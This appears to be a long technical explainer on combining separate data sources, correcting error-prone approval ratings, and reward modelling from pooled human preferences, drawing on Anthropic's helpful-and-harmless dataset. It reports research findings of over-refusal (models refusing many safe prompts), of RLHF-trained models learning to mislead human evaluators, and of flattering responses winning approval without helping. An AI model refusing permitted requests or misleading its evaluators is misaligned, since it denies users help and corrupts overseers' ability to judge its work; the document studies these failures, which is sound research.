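In the provider's case, an analyst would give each rater's record the outcome of a randomly chosen conversation about the same type of fault. In the resulting file, 82.5% of preferred responses would be paired with a successful outcome, compared with about 51% of the others. This gap is not good evidence for training on preferences, because it arises only from raters preferring more of the responses about simple faults, which are also easier to solve. Among complex faults, the analyst would copy successes into 45% of the records for both preferred responses and the others.

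The procedure relies on the conditional independence assumption,

P(L, Y | w) = P(L | w) P(Y | w),

which holds that, within each type of fault, a rater's preference has no connection with whether the response helps. With correlations, the same assumption picks the middle of the range, 0.48 in the example above. Koo, Lim and Sohn (2026), in *Statistical Matching via Schrödinger Bridge beyond Conditional Independence*, spell out an awkward consequence. Once we know the shared variables, the copied variable can't improve any prediction. The provider wanted to find out whether preferences predict help for a given question, and matching assumes that they don't.

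The errors can be large. In *Statistical Matching for Categorical Data*, D'Orazio, Di Zio and Scanu (2006) randomly split the records of 2,313 employees from a pilot survey for the Italian census into two files, one with age and profession and the other with age and education. Matching the files on age alone gave an estimate that about 6% of the employees were managers with no more than compulsory schooling. The original records contained none, and the researchers treated the combination as impossible. The estimate for managers aged 23 to 64 with a degree was 2.2%, but the true share was 9.5%.

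Ruling out impossible combinations greatly narrowed the range of possible values. If nobody with only compulsory schooling can be a manager or a clerk, everyone with that schooling must belong to the remaining category, workers. For workers aged 23 to 64 with that schooling, the possible share had run from 0 to about 33%. The constraints reduced it to a single value of 33.4%, close to the true 32.8%. An internet provider has few rules this firm, because some faults clear up by themselves even after a useless response.

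The usual quality checks don't detect the problem either. Rässler explains that analysts can normally check only whether a copied variable keeps its distribution and its relationships with the shared variables. A matched file can pass both tests whatever the true relationship between the signals is. Checking individual entries can also mislead, as the statistician Donald Rubin showed with a coin-toss example that Rässler retells. In the provider's case, marking every missing outcome as a success would be right 70% of the time, but it would produce a file in which every response works. Drawing successes at random at the correct rate would avoid that distortion but be right only 58% of the time.

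Developers can make the same assumption with newer tools, for example by training a model on the outcomes file to predict whether a response will help, then adding its predictions to the preference file. The model may read the whole conversation, which is a much richer shared variable than the type of fault. But if the person who judged the response knew something that isn't in the text, the predicted outcomes won't capture how that knowledge relates to the label. The model in *GRAM-R²* that wrote reasons for a million labelled examples had an advantage because it learned from examples with both labels and reasons.

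#### What a few complete records can add

Koo and colleagues use a small number of complete records to relax the assumption of conditional independence. Their method starts with the distribution that conditional independence implies and makes some pairs of values more likely. In one version, these are pairs whose values tend to occur with similar values of the shared variable. A tuning parameter controls the size of the change, and the researchers chose its value by testing predictions on 50 complete records.

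In a simulation, each of the two separately recorded variables had a correlation of 0.5 with the shared one. When their correlation with each other was 0.9, the method explained 72% of the variance in the target variable, compared with 26% using the shared variable alone and 73% using complete data. When that correlation was 0.3, close to the 0.25 that conditional independence implies, the method explained 21%, less than the shared variable alone.

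Their guarantee of exact recovery applies to normally distributed variables. For the version that uses only the separate files to decide which pairs are compatible, the guarantee also requires the relationship that remains after accounting for the shared variable to have the same sign as the relationship that runs through the shared variable. That assumption is doubtful for preferences and benefits. For example, longer responses might be both more popular and more helpful overall, while among responses of the same length, people might prefer flattering ones that help less.

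### The fused-data framework

*Towards a Unified Theory for Semiparametric Data Fusion with Individual-Level Data* (Graham, Carone and Rotnitzky, 2024) gives a general method for working out what can be learned by combining separate datasets. The analyst first defines an ideal record, which would contain every relevant variable for a member of the target population. The analyst then lists the conditional distributions that each source shares with that population, and uses only those.

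A quantity is identifiable if it depends on the ideal distribution only through the conditionals on the list. The provider's three files contribute P(L), P(R) and P*(Y). These identify the share of responses that help, but not the share of preferred responses that help, because nothing on the list connects L with Y.

A quantity can be identifiable even when the whole ideal distribution is not. Graham and colleagues give the example of carrying a treatment effect over to a new population, which is the same problem as carrying raters' preferences over to users. The calculation doesn't depend on who would normally receive the treatment in the new population, so infinitely many ways of assigning it there are compatible with the same effect.

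In an ordinary missing-data problem, a researcher draws a random sample from the target population and some entries go missing. If the provider phoned a random sample of customers and only half answered, it would have to ask whether those who answered differ from the rest. With fused data, by contrast, a source's records may be complete and still not be a random sample from the target population. If every rater had filled in every field, the provider would still have records of raters rather than customers. In this framework, the remaining fields must be enough to estimate the shared conditionals, but the reason a field is absent doesn't matter.

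This makes the assumptions explicit but doesn't justify them. Graham and colleagues leave the justification to whoever knows how each source collected its data. The provider can still use the list to decide which two signals it most needs to collect together.

### Joining reasons to outcomes

One option is to collect records that contain both R and Y. The provider has some old conversations with known outcomes, and engineers say whether the assistant's instructions fit the customer's router. R is 1 if they cite good fit as a reason in favour of the response and 0 otherwise. The problem was solved in 70% of conversations with R = 1 and 40% of those with R = 0.

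The provider also has two new versions of the assistant that no customer has used. Engineers read what each version wrote in reply to the same random sample of customers' questions. They gave good fit as a reason for 80% of the first version's responses and 50% of the second's. The provider can now combine the two sets of records with a formula like the one for tax returns:

P*(Y | do(a)) = Σ_r P(Y | r) P(r | a).

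The first version scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the second scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. (Economists use a calculation of the same form, called a surrogate index, to predict late outcomes from early measurements.)

Most importantly, the formula requires R to capture everything in the response that affects Y. Suppose the first version fits more routers because its long instructions cover many models, but their length makes some customers give up. If this lowers the chance of success by 15 percentage points whether or not the instructions fit, the first version helps only 49% of customers. The second helps 55%, so the formula ranks the two versions in the wrong order.

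Written reasons may often fail this condition. An engineer's comment matters only if it records something about the response that affects a customer's connection, since the comment itself has no effect. Engineers probably write down what they notice as engineers, which may not include a tone that puts customers off. Recording more reasons helps, but each combination of reasons then needs enough outcomes to estimate its success rate.

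The formula has several other requirements:

| Condition | How it could fail here |
|---|---|
| Nothing hidden affects both R and Y | Skilled customers describe their routers precisely, so they get instructions that fit, and they are also better at repairs |
| P(Y \| r) is the same in the old conversations and among future customers | Newer routers are harder to repair |
| P(r \| a) applies to the target's questions | The questions engineers read came mostly from people with one common router |
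| Engineers use the reason in the same way in both sets of records | Engineers who know that a repair failed look harder for a bad fit |
| Every reason that a new version can receive also occurs with outcomes | A new version sends people to a technician, which the old one never did |

The provider can prevent some of these failures, for example by hiding outcomes from the engineers. It can also measure customers' skill, C, and, if both sets of records include C, use Σ_c Σ_r P(Y | r, c) P(r | a, c) P*(c). This removes the confounding by skill in the first row of the table but does not address the length of the instructions.

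Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen (2019), in *Causal Effect Identification from Multiple Incomplete Data Sources*, solve a more complicated case of joining files through a shared variable, in which a company wants to know how an employee's performance affects their salary. Its staff register records salary, bonus, education and performance. An anonymous survey records attitude, bonus and performance, but nobody can match its answers to the register. Attitude may affect both performance and bonus, so the register alone isn't enough.

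Their solution uses the survey to work out how performance affects the bonus, averaging over attitudes. It then uses the register to work out how salary depends on performance and bonus, averaging over education. Combining the two gives the effect of performance on salary, even though no record holds both attitude and salary.

The researchers found the formula with a program that searches through applications of the do-calculus. Any formula the program finds is correct. But they don't know whether the search is complete for arbitrary collections of files like these, so a failed search doesn't prove that no formula exists.

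#### When no one can collect joined records

The provider might be unable to match any reasons with outcomes but still be able to give each version to randomly chosen customers. It would find that the first version helps 64% of them and the second 55%, while the engineers' separate file gives the fit rates of 80% and 50%. If u is the success rate with good fit and v the rate without it, then

0.8u + 0.2v = 0.64 and 0.5u + 0.5v = 0.55.

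The only solution is u = 0.7 and v = 0.4. The provider can use these rates to predict that a third version, which fits 90% of the time, would help 67% of customers.

The version acts as an instrument, which means it affects the outcome only by changing the fit. *Statistical Matching using Fractional Imputation* (2015) uses an instrument to replace conditional independence, and Graham and colleagues include a form of this approach with two separate samples in their framework. Assigning versions at random keeps customers' skill from biasing the answer, provided good fit raises everyone's chance of success by the same amount. But any effect of the version on success must still come through the fit.

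Two versions always produce a solution to these equations, so testing that requirement takes a third. If the third version helps only 50% of customers instead of the predicted 67%, something other than fit affects success, or good fit doesn't help everyone equally. Graham and colleagues describe the general principle that assuming a single target distribution fits every source can restrict what the data should look like.

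### Correcting approval with a validation sample

The provider can also collect records that hold both approval and benefit. Suppose customers now rate responses themselves, and 72% give a thumbs-up. The provider can treat this approval as an error-prone measure of benefit, as epidemiologists treat a quick test for a disease. It phones a small group of customers, called a validation sample, to find out whether the response solved their problem. Among those whose problem was solved, 90% had given a thumbs-up (the true-positive rate, t). Among the others, 30% had given one (the false-positive rate, f).

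If θ is the share of all customers who benefited and p is the approval rate, then

p = tθ + f(1 − θ), so θ = (p − f) / (t − f).

Here θ is (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 70%. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to the verdicts of language models that grade other models' answers.

The estimator depends on carrying over the right conditional probabilities. Suppose the provider had deliberately phoned equal numbers of customers with solved and unsolved problems, and instead of t and f had carried over the share of responses that helped among those approved and among the rest. Those shares would have been 75% and 12.5%. Applying them to the customers' ratings gives 0.72 × 0.75 + 0.28 × 0.125 = 57.5%, not 70%, because they depend on how common success was in the validation sample, while t and f describe how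 people respond to success and failure.

An earlier theory of data fusion didn't cover this case because, as Graham and colleagues explain, it required the shared conditionals from every source to fit into one way of factorising the ideal record. Here the provider's ratings supply the distribution of approval and the validation sample supplies the distribution of approval given benefit, which don't fit into the same factorisation. Graham and colleagues' more general framework covers both. It also allows error rates to vary with people's traits, as long as people with the same traits have the same error rates in the source and the target.

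#### When the error rates change

Suppose the false-positive rate among the provider's customers is really 0.50. Then θ is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 55%. Both possibilities produce exactly 72% approval, so the provider can't determine which is correct by collecting more thumbs-up ratings. If it knew nothing about the false-positive rate, the share who benefited could be anything from 0 to 80%.

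The rate can differ between the validation sample and the target because the mix of people differs. Suppose beginners approve of 60% of the responses that don't help them and experienced customers approve of 20%. If beginners make up a quarter of the unhelped customers in the validation sample and three quarters of those in the target, the overall rate rises from 30% to 50%, even though neither group's rate changes. The provider can solve this problem by correcting each group separately. Similarly, *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019) found that weighting a validation sample to resemble the study it was meant to correct could reduce the bias.

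Such adjustments don't help if the responses have changed. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explaining a refusal made participants substantially more satisfied with it, as long as refusals were infrequent. An assistant that explained its refusals better might therefore gain approval without solving more problems.

Training a model on people's judgements can also make its answers harder for people to judge correctly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often human evaluators misjudged a model's answers before and after this kind of training. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering with a task-specific reward, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. They accepted wrong answers much more often. A validation sample collected before training may therefore be least reliable when the provider uses it to check whether training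 worked.

Comparing two versions is especially risky. If both receive 72% approval but one has a false-positive rate of 0.3 and the other 0.5, the first helps 70% of customers and the second 55%. Using the same error rates for both would make them look equally helpful.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a worse case, in which an automatic judge graded two language models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts for both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but with a 95% interval from about −64 to +53 points.

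The interval was that wide because the judge could barely tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by t − f, so it magnifies errors more when the two rates are closer together. For the provider, t − f is 0.6, and a one-point error in the approval rate becomes an error of about 1.7 points in the estimated benefit. If t − f were 0.1, the same error would become ten points.

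The validation sample also needs to be large enough. With 100 helped and 100 unhelped customers in the sample, the standard error of the 70% is about four percentage points, however many ratings the provider collects. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the same correction to an automatic checker of film recommendations. Only three of the validation labels were for films outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative, which is impossible for a rate.

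In *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction*, Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2026) studied a related method for exposures such as diet and exercise. They proved that a correction borrowed from a somewhat different population usually leaves less bias than no correction, though there are exceptions. In the provider's case, if the true benefit is 55%, the mistaken estimate of 70% is only slightly better than the raw 72%.

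The provider can at least report how much its answer depends on the error rates. *Semiparametric Regression for Misclassified Competing Risks Data* (2026) does this with a parameter for the difference in error rates between the validation sample and the main study. The parameter is a log odds ratio, so it is zero when the rates are equal. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.3 to 0.5 corresponds to a value of about 0.85, and the provider could report that the share who benefited falls from 70% to 55% over that range. To find out its customers' actual rate, it would have to phone some of them after each change to the assistant.

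## Labellers with different aims: the helpful and harmless data

The internet provider could not answer its question because no record contained more than one signal. A dataset of complete records can have a similar gap if labellers with different aims judge different kinds of prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected a well-known dataset with this gap.

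### How Anthropic collected the data

Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that usually offered two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness part, they asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response, so the other response counts as the preferred one in training. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Over three rounds, they produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

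Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found that the prompts in its two parts shared only one topic, the interaction between worker and assistant. The helpfulness prompts covered subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness prompts covered subjects such as digital piracy and alcohol.

The workers also differed. About 30 regulars received the high-priority tasks, and a second group mainly did red-teaming. In Anthropic's survey of its workers, 39% of the second group were 45 or older, compared with 11% of the regulars. Who the workers were could therefore partly explain differences between the two sets of labels.

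The conversations also moved in opposite directions because each one continued from the response the worker had picked. Bai and colleagues think this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. After the first turn, the red-teaming data contained no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, and a flat refusal was probably enough to score highly. Many early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

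Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 conversations whose final response had been judged the more harmless of two. Only 12% of these responses declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44% were harmless because the model failed to give a proper answer. The remaining 44% were harmful, though less so than the alternative, so developers can't assume that a preferred response is an example of safe behaviour.

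### Why aim and prompt type cannot be told apart

Like expertise in the drug question, the labeller's aim is a confounder, because it affects both the prompts people write and the responses they choose. Anthropic recorded whether each comparison belongs to the helpful or the harmless part, so a developer could try to adjust for the aim. But the adjustment formula needs overlap, meaning judgements made under both aims on the same kinds of prompts, and the dataset has almost no helpfulness judgements on the prompts that red-teamers wrote.

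Suppose that someone asks how burglars open locked windows. One response explains the method and recommends better locks, and the other refuses. Red-teamers pick the explanation as the more harmful response 80% of the time. A developer wants to know what people would choose if they were judging helpfulness instead, and the data are consistent with two different worlds:

| Share preferring the explanation | World 1 | World 2 |
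|---|---|---|
| People judging harmlessness | 20% | 20% |
| People judging helpfulness | 90% | 20% |

In the first world, people's preferences depend on their aim. In the second, people prefer the assistant to refuse any question about crime, whatever their aim. Only the first row appears in the data. The second world is plausible because Anthropic's instructions told helpfulness workers that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests.

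This doesn't matter if a developer wants helpful answers to ordinary questions and caution on everything that resembles a red-teaming prompt. They can then train on the two parts as they are. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on only one part did much worse than chance on the other, but that models trained on both did well on both. They suggest that such a model may first classify the prompt and then apply the matching standard.

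This strategy fails when a harmless question looks like a harmful one. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models that lacked extensive safety training. After training on the whole dataset, GPT-2 Large refused 34% of the safe prompts in a test of excessive caution (compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part alone). It refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African American people and 30% of those that mentioned young people. The word "young" appears disproportionately in the helpfulness part, and words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part.

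The models may therefore have learned to treat the mention of certain groups as a sign of a harmful request. To test this, the researchers removed every prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms. GPT-2 Large's refusal rate on safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%, but Pythia's rose from 16% to 17%. Identity terms seem to explain part of the excessive caution in some models, but not all of it.

The two parts overlap slightly. Some red-teamers asked innocent questions, such as whether time only flows forward. Partway through the project, Anthropic also encouraged its regular workers to ask for help with tasks that merely sounded bad, such as turning an angry email full of swearing into a friendly one. The overlap is probably too small to show how the two aims differ across the dataset.

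### Adding the missing labels

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, filled the gap with labels from a language model. They were studying how reward models average over hidden differences between labellers, and noticed that a model could infer the labeller's aim from the prompt. They therefore chose half of the comparisons at random and asked GPT-3.5 to judge them by the opposite aim, with instructions based on those Anthropic gave its workers.

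Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the extended dataset to measure how much the overlap matters. They call a pair consistent if the labeller's aim matches the part of the dataset the pair came from, and inconsistent otherwise, as when a labeller judges helpfulness on a red-teaming prompt. The share of consistent pairs in the training data is ρ. At ρ = 1 the training data have the same structure as Anthropic's original dataset, while at ρ = 0.5 the aim can't be predicted from the type of prompt.

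They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with ρ running from 0.5 to 1 and half of the comparisons made under each aim. The models could see the aim but not which part of the dataset the prompt came from. Each model started from an embedding, a list of numbers that the language model Llama 3 8B computes to represent a prompt and response, and learned to turn it into a score. The researchers compared three designs:

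- The base model feeds the embedding and the aim into a single network.
- The multihead model uses one shared network to condense the embedding into 512 numbers, called a representation. A separate small network, or head, for each aim then turns the representation into a score.
- The adversarial model adds to the multihead model another small network, the adversary, which tries to guess the aim from the representation. The shared network learns to make this guess harder.

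The table gives the percentage of unseen comparisons whose label each model predicted correctly, averaged over five training runs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| ρ | Inconsistent: base | Inconsistent: multihead | Inconsistent: adversarial | Consistent: base | Consistent: multihead | Consistent: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
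| 0.6 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

When the training data had no inconsistent pairs, all three models scored below 55% on such pairs, and the adversarial model scored lowest. As ρ rose from 0.5 to 1, the adversarial model's accuracy on consistent pairs rose from 66.3% to 68.4%, while its accuracy on inconsistent pairs fell from 63.7% to 53.5%. A developer with only the original kind of data could test only on consistent pairs, so they would conclude that the model had improved.

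A small amount of overlap helped the adversarial model much more than the base model. Replacing 10% of the training data with inconsistent pairs raised the adversarial model's accuracy on such pairs by 5.4 percentage points, over half the gain from going to ρ = 0.5. The same change raised the base model's accuracy by only one point.

### What adversarial training removes

At ρ = 1, two rules fit the training labels equally well. One is to favour cautious responses when the aim is harmlessness, and the other is to favour them when the prompt is about crime. The base model can learn the second rule, which does not depend on the aim. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this by removing information about the prompt type from the representation.

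The adversary is trained to reduce its own error in guessing the aim, L_adv. The shared network and the heads are trained to reduce the error in predicting preferences, L_R, while the shared network is also trained to increase the adversary's error. The combined objective is

min (shared network, heads) max (adversary) L_R − λ L_adv,

where λ sets how much the second goal counts, and was 1 in the experiment. In practice, the program works out how the representation would have to change to help the adversary, then pushes the shared network in the opposite direction. This technique is called gradient reversal.

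The adversary predicts the labeller's aim because the training data don't include the type of prompt. When ρ is 0.9, anything that reveals the type also helps predict the aim, so training pushes the shared network to discard it. That pressure disappears when ρ is 0.5, because the type no longer helps predict the aim. This fits the results, in which the adversarial model's advantage over the multihead model on inconsistent pairs was largest when ρ was 0.8 or 0.9, at about 2.7 percentage points, and less than one point when ρ was 0.5.

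The method helps when overlap is scarce because each head has to apply what it learns to both types of prompt. At ρ = 0.9, the helpfulness head is trained on 13,500 comparisons on ordinary prompts and 1,500 on red-teaming prompts. If the representation no longer distinguishes the two types, the head can't learn a rule that works only for ordinary prompts. What it learns from ordinary prompts about clear or accurate responses carries over to red-teaming prompts, and the 1,500 red-teaming comparisons can correct it where the two conflict.

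At ρ = 1 there are no such comparisons to correct it. The two worlds in the burglary example have different right answers but produce the same training data, which would produce the same model, so no design can be right in both. Adversarial training can only add the assumption that people with a given aim value the same features in both types of prompt, which the data can't test.

The assumption also conflicts with another of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's arguments, that the best response often depends on the type of task. For example, a summary should usually be more concise than a story. If the prompt type affects what people want, removing all trace of it discards useful information. This did no visible harm in the experiment, since the adversarial model was slightly more accurate than the multihead model on consistent pairs at every value of ρ.

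#### Limits of the experiment

The inconsistent labels came from GPT-3.5 and the consistent ones from people, so lowering ρ also changed the mix of labellers. Some of the improvement on inconsistent pairs may have come from learning how GPT-3.5 judges rather than from understanding the two aims better. A selection diagram would show this difference in labellers as a node pointing at the label. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the same labellers, human or machine, judge every prompt by both aims.

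The labels are also noisy. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same aim as the original worker, it agreed with the worker 63% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers about as often, so GPT-3.5 may be a reasonable substitute. But with agreement this low, none of the accuracies in the table could have been very high.

More importantly, the models were given each labeller's aim. An ordinary chat log doesn't record whether a user wanted a thorough answer or a safe one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring aims from users' background, past conversations or stated reasons. Wrong inferences would bring back some of the confounding, and the experiment doesn't measure how much.

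### Two qualities that rarely conflict

Overlap can also be scarce among the qualities of the responses themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses from 0 to 5 on qualities including truthfulness and instruction-following. They created preference labels with the formula

reward = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following,

so that the response with the higher reward won. The reward models saw the texts and the winners but not the scores.

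Suppose one response is two points more truthful than another but one point worse at following instructions. The first response's reward is 0.25 lower, so it loses. A model that wrongly gave the two qualities equal weight would rate it 0.5 higher and choose it. If the first response were better on both qualities, any positive weights would give the right winner, so only pairs in which the qualities conflict can show how much each one matters.

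Such pairs become rare as the qualities become more correlated. If the differences between responses follow a normal distribution with correlation r and the same spread for both qualities, the share of pairs in conflict is

1/2 − arcsin(r)/π.

This is 50% when r is 0 and about 14% when r is 0.9. In a training set of 15,000 comparisons, like those in the experiment, the number of informative pairs would fall from 7,500 to about 2,200.

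The researchers trained models at four levels of correlation. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training data, and on pairs with a correlation of −0.8, in which the two qualities always conflicted.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy at the same correlation | Accuracy when the qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
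| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on conflicting pairs fell by 6.7 percentage points, while ordinary test accuracy fell by 1.7. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so a developer who used the dataset without changing it could expect a loss like the one in the third row.

Even at a correlation of 0.9, the two qualities favour different responses in some pairs, and enough of these pairs would determine the weights. If ρ were 1, the qualities would always differ by the same amount, and no number of comparisons could separate them. The labels follow an exact formula that covers only two qualities, whereas human preferences probably depend on many more, some of which may almost never vary independently.

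### Other methods and better data

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use gradient reversal differently. Their model divides its representation into a part that should contain what causes preferences and a part for everything else, such as length or flattery. Only the first part determines the score. An adversary is trained to predict preferences from the second part, and the network learns to remove from it whatever makes this possible. Another network is trained to reconstruct the original embedding from both parts, which discourages the model from discarding information.

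They trained one version on Anthropic's dataset and report better accuracy and less sensitivity to length and flattery than with earlier methods. Developers also don't have to list the misleading features in advance. But the method separates features by whether they help to predict the labels, and in Anthropic's data the prompt type helps because it reveals which standard the labeller applied. Nothing in the method therefore leads the model to treat prompt type as irrelevant, so the method seems unlikely to solve the problem of confounded aims.

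*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out that existing methods need further assumptions to identify hidden causes from text or images. More data of the same kind doesn't remove that need. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, standard methods soon stopped improving as the number of comparisons grew, because the extra samples reinforced their reliance on misleading features.

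Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that developers should change how they collect data instead of relying on better architectures. They recommend randomly assigning prompts and responses to a representative group of people, and generating pairs of responses that differ in only one quality. They add that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several settings may allow identification under weaker conditions.

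The simplest remedy for a dataset like Anthropic's is to ask some people to judge how helpful responses to red-teaming prompts are, and others to judge how harmless responses to ordinary prompts are. The results at ρ = 0.9 suggest that even 10% of the labels could make a large difference, although the right share might be quite different for another dataset.

A language model could supply these labels more cheaply. Anthropic moved towards AI judgements of harmlessness in *Constitutional AI* (2022), but still used human labels for helpfulness. A developer who uses a model's labels still needs a validation sample in which people judge some of the same prompts by the same aim.

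## Pooled votes from people who disagree

Anthropic recorded whether each labeller was judging helpfulness or harmlessness, but most differences between people aren't recorded in a dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include a labeller's income, how they read the instructions and possibly their state of mind. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest, so far without data, that distressing work could shift many raters' choices in the same direction, a bias that more labels would not average out.

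Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Suppose response B explains the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, and response A covers something else. For 70% of students, who are better off, A's reward is 1 higher than B's. For the other 30%, who need the money, it is 4 lower. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group chooses A 73.1% of the time and the second 1.8%, so A's share of the pooled votes is

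0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517.

A reward model without people's incomes as an input can fit this share only by scoring A about 0.07 higher than B. Training would then push the assistant towards leaving out the grant. But the average reward difference is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5, so B is better on average.

Pooling also differs from majority rule because it gives more influence to people with a strong preference, who vote almost unanimously, than to people with a slight one, who split their votes. If 60% of students were better off with A, it would get only 45% of the votes and lose, although most students would still prefer it. The extra influence is limited, because nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time. If the difference for the poorer 30% were −40 instead of −4, A would still win with 51% of the votes, while the average difference would fall to −11.3.

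### The Borda count

With more than two responses, the pooled ranking follows a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

B(a) = Σ_b D(b) P(a preferred to b),

where D(b) is the probability of drawing response b as the alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts.

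Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. If the model predicts too few wins for a response, raising that response's reward improves the fit. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate therefore equals its actual one:

B(a) = Σ_b D(b) sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)).

The right-hand side rises with r(a) and is the same function for every response, so the response with the higher count must have the higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every response its own score.

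Because the count includes D, its winner can depend on which alternatives the developer sampled. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equal-sized groups and three responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
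| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 beats response 1 with 50.2% of the votes, but response 1 beats response 3 more often (57.5%) than response 2 does (52.0%). If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two are equally common, response 2 has the highest Borda count. If response 3's share rises to 4%, response 1 has the highest count, even though no voter's preferences have changed. Collecting more data wouldn't settle which response should rank first.

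The two leaders in this example are almost tied, so we can't infer from it how often such reversals happen. Shirali and colleagues looked for them in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards they had estimated for groups with different political leanings. Sampling the answer options unequally could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136 of those. The rewards were estimated from survey answers with an assumed model of choice, so the rate for chatbot responses could be quite different. Chatbots raise an extra concern because a language model usually writes the alternatives itself, and Halpern and colleagues explain that many paraphrases of one answer can alter the scores of unrelated answers.

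### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

In a second hypothetical population, everyone's reward for A is 0.07 higher than for B, and they also choose A 51.7% of the time. If each person votes once and nobody records who voted, the two populations produce identical data, even though the average reward is higher for B in the first population and for A in the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, even if people always choose the response they value more, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any choice model in which probabilities vary continuously with rewards, including Bradley-Terry. Their result also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

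Shirali and colleagues target average reward partly because comparisons identify only differences in reward, so they can't show which group is worst off. A developer would need to know that to favour the worst-off group, but not to rank by average reward.

Some methods try to detect hidden context without recording it. In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of possible rewards for each response. One version scored each response near the bottom of its range, which penalized contested responses. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the model then preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time instead of 32%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. A wide range is a useful warning that votes were divided, but it doesn't show why.

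An even split between A and B has at least three possible explanations, according to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026). Everyone may be choosing inconsistently, half may always choose A and half always B, or nobody may have a preference but the form may force them to pick. A developer might respond to the first by averaging over more labels, to the second by personalising the assistant, and to the third by asking a better question, but can't tell from anonymous votes which of these to do.

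### What repeated votes add

Asking the same person about the same pair twice provides some of the missing information. If people have stable differences, one person will contradict themselves less often than two strangers will disagree. Saravanan and colleagues count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1 and prove that the gap between these two rates is half the variance of people's average votes. Among the students, two strangers disagree 49.9% of the time, while a single student contradicts themselves 28.6% of the time. In the uniform population, both rates are 49.9%.

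Two votes per person still don't identify the average reward difference, as a third population shows.

| | Students | Uniform population | Evenly divided population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward difference between A and B | +1 for 70%, −4 for 30% | +0.07 for everyone | +1.69 for half, −1.45 for half |
| Choose A when asked once | 51.7% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
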